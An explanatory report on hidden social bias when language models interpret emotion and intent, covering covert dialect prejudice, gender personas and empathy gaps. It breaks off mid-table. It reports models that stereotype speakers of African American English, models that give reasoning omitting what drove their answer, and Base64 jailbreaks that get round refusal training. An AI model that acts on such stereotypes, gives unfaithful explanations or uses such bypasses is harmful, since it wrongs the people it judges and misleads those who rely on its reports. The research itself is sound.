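# Hidden social bias when language models interpret emotion, intent and negotiation

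## What does a language model do when it interprets emotion or intent?

A large language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a piece of text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. People now use these models to judge other people's emotions and intentions, such as whether a customer is angry, whether a doctor sounded warm, or whether the other side in a negotiation means to walk away. The model may answer with a label, a score or a short description, any of which can be called a "reading".

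Software that sorts text by emotion is older than language models, but it used to need a large set of hand-labelled examples for each new task. A language model needs only the text and a list of possible labels, so it is now easy to classify anyone's writing or transcribed speech.

### Where organisations use these readings

The workplace has the best documentation. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, lists the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails" among the things that management software monitors. It surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, and TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) puts the share of US firms that monitor workers' conversations at 55%. (TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, and the figure covers management software in general, not only language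 models.)

Burger King announced in 2026 that it would roll out Patty, a headset chatbot that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons*, identifies Patty as a large language model. Listening for two phrases involves barely any interpretation, but Waite (2026), in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, reports on an app that must interpret workers' behavior because it judges how warmly they greet customers.

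In offices, it is harder to separate what the tools do from what is promised. Dunham's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses* (2026) reports that vendors such as Smarsh and Global Relay market tools that scan emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying. Other tools track the mood of a team's Slack messages. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Green (*Employee listening*, 2026) that these tools can flag a drop in tone but not its cause. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, then used the scores to choose whom to lay off. The scores allegedly measured productivity, not emotion, but they drew on some of the same data that emotion tools use. A judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious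 questions" in the case.

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) write in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* that contact centres want live emotion detection to calm angry customers, tailor replies and check quality. Companies usually keep their service logs private, which makes outside checking hard. Researchers use models in place of human coders. In *Can Language Models Understand Social Behavior in Clinical Conversations?*, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three models rate 20 social signals, such as warmth, dominance and irritation, in transcripts of real clinic visits.

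Less is publicly documented about the use of language models in mental health, hiring and dispute resolution. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) names mental health support as an application of emotion recognition, and *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) names therapeutic chatbots, but neither paper documents a particular system in use. There is no technical barrier to using the method in these fields, since an interview transcript or a mediator's inbox can go through the same procedure as a Slack channel.

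### From a message to a label

Suppose a buyer on a second-hand marketplace asks for a discount and the seller replies: "Price is in the listing. Pick up by 6 or I sell it to someone else." The marketplace wants to flag hostile sellers, so it sends the reply to a language model. Aarab describes one standard way to get a label from the model.

1. Software joins an instruction, the seller's message and a menu of lettered options (A for anger, B for neutral, C for joy, D for sadness) into a single text, the prompt. The prompt breaks off just where the answer letter should come.
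2. The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
3. The model converts every token into a long list of numbers and revises those lists through many layers of calculation, each time mixing in information from other tokens. These lists are its internal representations.
4. At the last position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for what comes next. The software keeps only the scores for A, B, C and D, rescales them so that they add up to one, and reports the highest.

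Suppose the result is 0.55 for anger, 0.41 for neutral and 0.04 for the other two combined. The marketplace's dashboard shows "anger". The list of options strongly influenced this result, because "busy" and "firm" were not on it and so could not get any share. The 0.55 is anger's share of the model's next-token probability among the four letters. Whether that number matches how often such labels are right is a separate question, called calibration.

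Another method lets the model write its answer freely and then searches the answer for a label. *Beyond the Next Token* (2025) describes both methods as incomplete, because the first looks at a single token position and the second at only one of the many answers the model could have produced. Like the choice of method, the wording of the labels can affect the result even though it has nothing to do with the seller. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a two-token label such as "very positive" gets a lower raw probability because its probability is the product of two token probabilities.

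Researchers understand the third step better than they used to. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave one direction per emotion in the model's internal number space. These directions affect the model's output. For example, the one for "sad" raises the probability of tokens like "grief", "tears" and "lonely". Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also found emotion encoded as directions, with a structure that held across eight datasets in five languages.

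These directions respond to meaning in context, not just to emotional words. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user writes that they feel great after taking a painkiller, and only the dose changes, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. Early layers show no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" direction becomes much more active for the dangerous dose, even though the user expresses only relief. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as an assessment of the situation rather than of the user's expressed state. They also stress that such representations do not imply that the model feels anything. For the seller, this means an "anger" label may rest partly on how people usually feel in that situation and only partly on what this person wrote.

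The prompt also left out the seller's tone of voice, the history behind the exchange, and her own account of the reply. Perhaps the buyer had already asked four times, or perhaps the seller writes to everybody like that. She might say that she typed the reply between two customers and felt nothing in particular.

Missing context appears to make emotions harder to identify, for both models and people. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 social media posts whose writers described the event behind each post and labelled their own emotions. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and false ones. A small model scored 0.51 when trained on the posts and 0.60 when trained on the writers' descriptions of the events. Human readers scored 0.61 on the quarter of posts where their idea of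 the event was closest to the writer's, and 0.34 on the quarter where it was furthest off.

### Felt emotion, apparent emotion and intention

"The seller is angry" can mean that she feels anger, or that people who read her message would say she does. Researchers call the latter apparent emotion. Knowing her mood is not enough to determine her intention, such as whether she will really sell to someone else at six o'clock. Users of these systems constantly confuse felt emotion, apparent emotion and intention, partly because dashboards show the same kind of label for each.

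The only direct evidence of felt emotion is the person's own report, which is imperfect. People misremember or give the answer that looks better, and Li and colleagues concede that nobody can verify a self-report from outside. Labels from observers can be used to check only apparent emotion. To check an intention, one has to ask the person or wait and see what they do.

Datasets labelled "intent" cover a range of tasks, as two in Aarab's benchmark show. One sorts short questions to a bank's assistant into 77 kinds of request, such as freezing a card. The other records whether a sentence about a social group was meant to offend, which models have to predict from the text alone. A good score on either is weak evidence that a model can tell whether a negotiator is bluffing.

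The gap between felt and apparent emotion is large wherever researchers have measured both. In the study closest to the seller's case, Labat and colleagues collected 2,148 written customer-service chats from 179 people. Three outside annotators labelled the customers' emotions, and the customers labelled their own first conversation afterwards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.61 and with the customers at 0.21. Customers reported relief where annotators labelled gratitude, presumably because people who are relieved write "thank you". Some of the annoyance that customers reported looked neutral to the annotators.

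Bagdon and colleagues also found that pairs of readers agreed more with each other (F1 of 0.57) than with the post's author (0.47). In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the author felt differed from the main one they expressed, and both readers and models did much worse on those posts. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model described images of people working alongside robots. Its descriptions were more similar to observers' labels (a similarity score of 0.860) than to the workers' own reports (0.693).

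Agreement among labellers cannot show what a system measures. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that listeners who agree perfectly may still be judging something other than what the study was meant to measure. In most published tests, "accurate" means "agrees with observers". Bedmutha and colleagues say this openly about their clinic transcripts.

Language models can be better than strangers at recognizing a writer's emotions, though they are still wrong very often. Li and colleagues had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then asked other people and five language models from 2024 to recover those labels. The models scored 0.40. Annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of the three scored 0.28. In Bagdon and colleagues' study, the small trained model beat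 individual readers, but its lead over a majority vote of three readers was not statistically reliable.

### Biased or merely inaccurate

A model can misread a message without being biased. Social bias is a systematic difference in how people are treated or described that depends on their social group rather than the relevant facts. A model can show this bias only if the text contains a group cue, which is anything that signals a social group, such as a name, a pronoun, a dialect or a stated nationality. The seller's message has no group cue, but a real marketplace would probably send the seller's name with it.

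A swap test changes only the group cue and checks whether the model's reading changes. If "anger" becomes "neutral" when Emily is changed to Greg, either the name caused the change or it was chance, so researchers run many swaps. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs and made two copies of each, one with the gender swapped and one with it removed. Several models labeled all three versions under the same instruction, and the study compared those labels with each other rather than with a "correct" answer. A swap test therefore works without knowing what the person felt, but it cannot show which reading was right.

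Anyone who has trustworthy labels can also measure a system's error rates. The false positive rate is the share of cases without a trait that the system labels as having it. The counts below are invented and describe a system that checks 200 messages for anger from each of two groups of sellers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers who were not angry | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged as angry anyway | 8 | 24 |
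| False positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Sellers who were angry | 40 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 20 | 36 |
| Correct labels overall | 172 of 200 (86%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

Overall accuracy is 86% for both groups, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure for everyone. Yet a calm seller in Group B is three times as likely to be flagged as a calm seller in Group A. If flags lead to suspensions, calm sellers in Group B will be wrongly suspended more often. A system that treated both groups the way this one treats Group B would be even-handed on this measure and still 86% accurate overall, but it would wrongly flag 48 calm sellers instead of 32.

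The table alone does not show why the gap exists. The model may respond to names, or sellers in Group B may write more curtly and the model may read any curt message as angry, whoever sent it. A test that swaps the names would detect the first cause but miss the second. Both count as social bias under the definition above, because the model treats equally calm people differently depending on their group, but they need different fixes.

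A model can be more accurate than others but less even-handed. Of the three models that Bedmutha and colleagues tried on clinic transcripts, the largest, LLaMA, tended to do best overall. But it behaved differently for White and non-White patients, while the two smaller models showed no sign of disparate impact.

The result of such a comparison depends on who decided which people "were not angry". If those labels come from observers who themselves read anger into Group B's ordinary way of writing, many of the 24 false positives will count as correct answers. The gap will then disappear from the table, even though the system treats every seller as it did before.

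## How do social stereotypes enter a model and stay hidden?

A model picks up social stereotypes, such as treating one seller's name as more hostile than another's, from the text it learns to predict rather than from rules that developers write. Later training mostly affects the model's statements about groups, and has much less effect on its judgements of individuals. This is why researchers distinguish overt bias, which appears when someone asks a model about a group by name, from covert bias, which appears only in the model's judgements of individual people.

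### How associations get into the numbers

Researchers first showed this on word embeddings, a simpler tool that came before large language models. An embedding turns each word into a list of a few hundred numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words with similar surroundings get similar lists, so a first name gets a list similar to those of the words people tend to write around it.

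Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, measured that closeness by adapting the Implicit Association Test. (*Science* published the final version in 2017, under the names Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan.) In the psychological test, people sort words under time pressure, and a fast response to a pairing such as flowers with pleasant words counts as a sign that the person links the two. An embedding has no reaction times. The researchers used cosine similarity instead, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The association of a word *w* with a set *A* of pleasant words, as against a set *B* of unpleasant ones, is

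$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

To compare two sets of names, *X* and *Y*, the test takes the difference between their average associations and divides it by the standard deviation across all the names:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

Here is a small case with four names from the study and invented similarities.

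| Name | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily (*X*) | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Greg (*X*) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Lakisha (*Y*) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Jamal (*Y*) | 0.17 | 0.19 | −0.02 |

The *X* names average 0.08 and the *Y* names 0.02. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.05, so *d* = 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2, out of a maximum of 2. Because *d* describes sets of names, it doesn't guarantee that every *X* name scores higher than every *Y* name. Here, Lakisha scores higher than Greg.

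On a real embedding, built from 840 billion tokens of web text, the 2016 draft reports an effect size of *d* = 1.50 favouring flowers over insects and 1.41 favouring European American over African American names. Male names were more strongly associated with career words and female names with family words (*d* = 1.81). Other associations were accurate. The gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. The same arithmetic produces both the accurate and the prejudiced associations and does not distinguish between them.

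Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also worked out how this bias would affect a crude tool that scores a film review by adding up how pleasant its words are. Changing a character's name from a European American one to an African American one would lower the review's score, even though the reviewer's opinion is the same.

A large language model recalculates its lists of numbers for every sentence instead of keeping one per word. But it still learns by predicting human text, so it can learn associations with a dialect just as it can with a name. The most studied dialect is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken in many African American communities. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found AAE in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove it disproportionately.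 Some of the AAE on the web is parody by outsiders.

### What later training leaves alone

Developers try to remove prejudice by filtering abusive material out of the training text and then training the model on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. An answer that insults a racial group scores badly, so the model mostly stops producing such answers.

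If a model labels a seller "hostile", those raters see what looks like an ordinary judgement of an ordinary message. They don't see which label the same message would have received in another dialect, so they have no reason to object. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of two dialects equally. They offer this as an explanation for their findings but did not test it by adding such examples. Feedback may even make the bias worse, because reward models often score text in African American English lower, according to work that Haq and Saldías summarise.

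Some more direct evidence suggests that this kind of training can backfire. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares the same models before and after alignment, the training meant to make them follow human values. It concludes that alignment increased implicit bias by making the models less likely to recognize race, especially when a word such as "black" was ambiguous. When a model does not recognize that a sentence involves race, it does not apply what it learned about avoiding racism.

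Alignment training can also be narrow in areas unrelated to prejudice. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt showed in *Jailbroken* (2023) that models trained to refuse harmful requests would sometimes answer the same requests written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Their study does not concern social bias, so it supports only the general point that alignment training can be narrow.

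### The matched guise experiments

The study by Hofmann and colleagues, published in *Nature*, made covert bias in language models widely known. They borrowed its design from the matched guise experiment in sociolinguistics, a swap test with dialect as the group cue. People listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers, and the researcher looks for differences in the ratings that the content cannot explain.

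For the text version they used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its twin begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective *x* they averaged the log of the ratio over all *n* pairs:

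$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x \mid \text{AAE text } i)}{P(x \mid \text{standard text } i)}$$

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the African American English (AAE) version of a tweet and 0.001 after the standard English version. The ratio is 2, and its log is about 0.69. If the average log ratio across tweets is positive, the model associates the word more strongly with AAE. A looser version of the test used 2,000 unrelated tweets per dialect, because people who speak differently often write about different things. Its results agreed with those from the matched tweets.

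The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun at Princeton in 1933, that asked Americans to pick the words that best described various ethnic groups. For the overt comparison, the researchers named the group ("Black" or "White") in the prompt instead of including tweets. Their 2024 preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the top five words in each condition. Four OpenAI models show the pattern.

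| Model | Human feedback | Race named (overt) | Text in AAE (covert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | no | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT3 | no | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT3.5 | yes | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
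| GPT4 | yes | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The overt column improves sharply once human feedback comes in, while the covert column hardly moves. By crowd-sourced ratings of how favourable each word is, the covert lists were more negative than anything Americans said about African Americans in any of the Princeton studies, including the one from 1933. (That comparison rests on five words per list, chosen from a fixed menu.)

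Single features of AAE, such as "finna" for the near future or "be" for habitual actions, were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random noise, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the stereotypes.

When the same method used job titles instead of adjectives, the models linked standard English to psychologist, professor and economist, and AAE to cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Occupations that the models linked more strongly to AAE tended to have lower prestige, but the strength of this link accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

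For the criminal verdicts, the prompt described a trial in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted". The models convicted in 68.7% of cases with AAE texts and 62.1% with standard ones. When the prompt said that the person had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% with standard ones. No court decides cases this way, and the tweets had nothing to do with any crime. The researchers deliberately left out real evidence so that only dialect could make a difference. The results therefore show that dialect can change a decision when there is no other evidence, but not how much it would matter alongside the evidence in a real case.

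The researchers then tested the two remedies that the industry relied on at the time, larger models and training with human feedback. Across 11 model versions, excluding GPT4, larger models predicted AAE text better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. To test human feedback, the researchers compared GPT3 with GPT3.5. Overt stereotypes became weaker and much more favourable, while covert stereotypes did not change significantly in either respect. The researchers claim in their discussion that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but their comparison does not establish this. The gap between overt and covert bias grew because only overt bias improved.

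### Repeating the test on newer models

All of those models are old by now, but newer ones still respond to dialect. In the largest replication, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 pairs of short texts in the two dialects and asked each model yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models called the AAE version professional 77 percentage points less often than the other version, and called its writer hireable 31 points less often. The direction of the difference was the same for all 19 models on both questions, and also on anger. Sixteen models rated the AAE writer as less intelligent.

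The 77-point gap on "professional" may partly reflect formality, because Törnberg's AAE texts are full of forms such as "ain't" and "gon'" that many readers would call informal whoever wrote them. The gaps on hireability and intelligence are smaller but still large, and they are harder to explain by formality.

Törnberg also tested names by changing only the first name in 211 short biographies, and his results differ from those of older studies. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3 and 8 points respectively. Other judgements still followed stereotypes, with Black names lowering ratings of self-discipline by 6 points. But most effects of names were tiny, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained hardest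 against the bias that is easiest to audit, a lower hiring score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", and have overcorrected. His data fit this explanation, but he could not check it because he had no access to the companies' training.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three newer models rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the gaps were mostly small to moderate. The gap in ratings of how articulate the tweet was, about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, was among the largest, and there was almost no gap in determination.

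Kondapally and colleagues also report a disagreement with Hofmann and colleagues. Telling the models which dialect a tweet was in did not reliably reduce the bias, and it made the bias worse for two of the three models when two tweets were shown together. However, Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and left the tweet in it. A model could have learned to speak well of Black people and still rate a tweet lower because it was labeled "AAVE" (another name for AAE). The newer result therefore does not show that the earlier gap between overt and covert bias has closed.

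Abdullah and Orji (2026) give the most conservative estimates in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 260 sentences and imagined the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. Negative adjectives were roughly 17% more probable after African American English than after standard English, and 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin, but formal Nigerian English made them less probable. Since both Nigerian varieties indicate the same nationality, prestige must matter as well as origin.

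Abdullah and Orji then measured how much the scores move when the change is meaningless, by replacing the dialect sentences with trivial preferences, such as liking red or liking blue. Few such studies run this check. The trivial preferences also moved the scores, and dialect moved them only modestly more. Some of the shifts also didn't fit a stereotype, since Pidgin raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate. Part of the effect may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the dialect, which spreads probability over many adjectives, good and bad.

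### Choosing between two people

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for hidden bias in models whose internal numbers are not public. They first noted that GPT-4 showed almost no bias on standard tests. On questions that gave too little information to blame anyone, it correctly answered "not enough info" 98% of the time.

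They then ran two tests of their own on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, all trained with human feedback. The tests cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

The word association test gives a model a shuffled list of words and two labels, and asks it to write one label after each word. For gender and science, the words are school subjects and the labels might be "girl" and "boy". The score adds the share of "girl" labels that went to humanities to the share of "boy" labels that went to science, then subtracts 1. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 used each label seven times, giving "girl" to five humanities subjects and "boy" to five science subjects, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white" and the 16 words were pleasant or unpleasant, it once labeled every unpleasant word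 "black" and every pleasant word "white", for the maximum score of 1.

In the relative decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then gives each a role. GPT-4, for example, described a married couple, Julia and Ben, and tended to assign Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. In a hiring version, it tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. A fair model would make the stereotyped assignment half the time. Averaged over the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes showed an effect on each test, though not the same 19. The two tests about sexual orientation leaned in favour of gay people. Bias was weaker in decisions than in word associations.

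When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, much of the bias disappeared. Its answer was yes 91% of the time for female students studying science and 100% of the time for those studying humanities. This is partly because separate questions let a model answer yes for everybody, and a 5-point scale can round a slight preference away. In a choice between two people, somebody must get the lesser role, so a model that slightly favours Ben every time will give him the better job every time. Bai and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that human feedback may have strengthened the biases that comparisons bring out, because the feedback itself consists of comparisons.

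Kondapally and colleagues found the same with dialect. When their models rated both versions of a tweet together, the gaps generally grew, and the average effect for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 rose by about 52%. Some other versions of Llama did not consistently show this pattern. In the marketplace from the previous section, a check of individual "hostile" labels could therefore find no bias even when a ranking of sellers by hostility is biased.

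Forced choices between identical candidates may also overstate how much a bias affects real decisions. Real candidates usually differ in merit, and the bias may have little effect when they do.

### Does an association amount to harm?

Researchers have criticised word-association tests since the embedding version. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the embedding test systematically overestimates bias, and *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that it mixes explicit and implicit bias and so measures neither properly. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Apsel and Jones review a long debate over whether even the human version captures hidden attitudes, or only which ideas often occur together in a person's surroundings. On the second view, an association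 in a model records how people write. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs such a record to recognise stereotypes.

A ratio can also make a small difference look large. If dialect raises the probability of "shady" from 1 in 10,000 to 1.7 in 10,000, that is a 70% increase, but the model will still almost never produce the word.

Associations matter in practice if they predict decisions, and Bai and colleagues found that they did in GPT-4. The odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times as high at the maximum association as at none. But they put the word list and the decision in a single prompt, so the list may have influenced the decision that followed it. They also concede that the decision tasks closely mirror the word lists, which makes a link easier to find than it would be in ordinary use.

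In Törnberg's results for names, the same models that rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined also rated them as more hireable, so predicting the hiring scores from the associations would have given the wrong direction. For dialect, the associations and the hiring scores pointed the same way. An association is therefore a good reason to test the particular reading that a deployer (the organisation using the system on people) cares about, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

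### Why a model's reasons leave out the cue

Asking a model why it labelled a message as hostile may not reveal a hidden bias. Most models will readily generate an explanation, but they produce it in the same way as the label, based on what a plausible reason looks like. People explain why a message sounds hostile by pointing to its wording, so the model generates the same kind of explanation. That explanation may not match the calculation that raised the probability of "hostile".

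*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that the reasoning GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude give for their answers can omit what influenced them. In one experiment, the models were given worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. They then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasoning that supported A but did not mention the pattern. On questions about people from different social groups, their reasoning justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

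Hofmann and colleagues chose not to collect justifications for the verdicts in their trials, partly because a model's justifications often don't match what it does. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own biased answers, and it mostly found nothing wrong with them. Törnberg, who tested 19 models, including recent ones, writes that models rarely acknowledge such biases when asked to justify their labels, but he gives no figures for this.

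Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this can change the answer. Apsel and Jones gave four model families Bai's word association test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
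| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

With reasoning, scores fell sharply for GPT and Claude, although the GPT row compares two different models. Gemini and Llama showed no reliable change. The scores fell most on well-known stereotypes, such as race and guilt or gender and careers, while associations unrelated to social groups did not weaken. It seems that some models detect a sensitive topic when they write out their reasoning, rather than that reasoning weakens associations in general. If so, reasoning would help least where the cue is hardest to detect, as with a dialect that is never named. Apsel and Jones did not test dialect, and a lower score does not show that the written steps mention everything that influenced the answer.

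If the marketplace asks why the seller's message was rated hostile, the explanation may be that the message is curt and sets an ultimatum, which is true whoever sent it. A swap test can show whether the seller's name or dialect contributed to the rating.

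## Do models interpret emotion differently in different groups?

Models' emotion labels vary with a person's social group, but how much depends on the task. A model told to answer as a woman names sadness more often, and anger less often, than one told to answer as a man. When models label someone else's emotion, they give women and men nearly the same labels overall. The clearest problem is with dialect. Several models wrongly label text in African American English (AAE) as angry more than twice as often as other text.

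### Answering as a member of a group

A persona prompt instructs a model to answer as a member of a given group. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024), the first broad study of gender and emotion in language models, used such prompts with five models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The prompts, in three wordings, told each model to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel during an event. The 7,586 event descriptions came from ISEAR, a survey that asked about 3,000 people to recall times when they had felt each of seven emotions.

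| Answer | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |

All five models showed the pattern, but to very different degrees. Llama 2 70B answered "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman, while Mistral 7B had the smallest gaps. Still, for 53% of the events where the models answered "anger" as a man, they also answered "anger" as a woman.

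In one survey entry, a woman mentioned a serious argument with "a dear person" and reported feeling anger. Llama 2 7B answered "anger" when responding as a man and "sadness" when responding as a woman, so the stereotype led it to misidentify what she had felt.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers made Llama 2 13B choose among the survey's seven emotions and compared its choices with the respondents' reports. With a male persona, the model identified 93% of the anger events, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were right. With a female persona, it identified 49% of them, and 81% of its "anger" answers were right. The female persona overused "sadness" instead, identifying 98% of the sad events but getting fewer than half of its "sadness" answers right.

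Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes rather than people's lived experience. This conclusion is fair for the events they studied, but the survey asked everyone for an example of every emotion, so it cannot show whether women are sad more often than men in everyday life.

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, tested many more groups and used a much finer emotion vocabulary. They had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. Llama 3.1 405B then completed a sentence such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". Only the persona changed, so the number of different answers directly measures its effect.

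| Personas compared | Scenarios with different answers, out of 2,700 |
|---|---|
| Man and woman | 419 (16%) |
| American and Asian | 531 (20%) |
| High and low income | 707 (26%) |
| Able-bodied and physically disabled | 744 (28%) |
| Aged 10 and aged 70 | 798 (30%) |

Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a ten-year-old and a seventy-year-old could well feel differently about the same event. Others look like caricature. When answering as an Asian person, the model replaced many kinds of anger, fear and sadness with "shame", and when answering as a Hindu, it favoured "guilt". When answering as a physically disabled person, it wrongly answered "frustration" for 26.5% of the scenarios.

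Llama was also less accurate when given the persona of a woman, a Black person or a person with a low income than when given that of a man, a White person or a person with a high income. It was least accurate as a low-income Black woman. An answer counted as accurate if Llama recovered the word GPT-4o had started from. With no persona, Llama did so only 15.2% of the time, or 87.1% when the researchers grouped the words into six broad emotions. The accuracy gaps therefore measure how far a persona moves Llama's interpretation of an emotion away from GPT-4o's.

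Okawa and colleagues also gave 135 of the scenarios to 60 people and argue that the model's biases mirror human ones. Black participants and Black personas both tended to label fear as anger, and women and female personas both tended to label anger as fear. But women were more accurate than men, while the model was less accurate with female personas than with male ones. The racial comparison is also weak because it included just 16 Black participants and two Asian ones.

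### Empathy gaps between groups

*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) assigns an identity to both the observer and the person feeling the emotion. The model plays the observer, such as a White person, and estimates from 0 to 100 how strongly the other person, such as a Black person, felt an emotion. The prompt names the emotion, for example sadness after a job rejection, so the model judges only its strength.

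The study ran 6,050 real events through pairings of 18 racial or ethnic labels, 21 nationalities and five religions. For each pair of identities, the researchers averaged the estimates over all events to get an intensity *I*. They then subtracted the mean *μ* of all the pairs and divided by their standard deviation *σ*. The empathy gap is the difference between pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups:

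$$\delta = \text{mean}_{\text{same group}}\left(\frac{I-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \text{mean}_{\text{different groups}}\left(\frac{I-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

A positive gap means that the model attributes stronger feelings to people who share the observer's group.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
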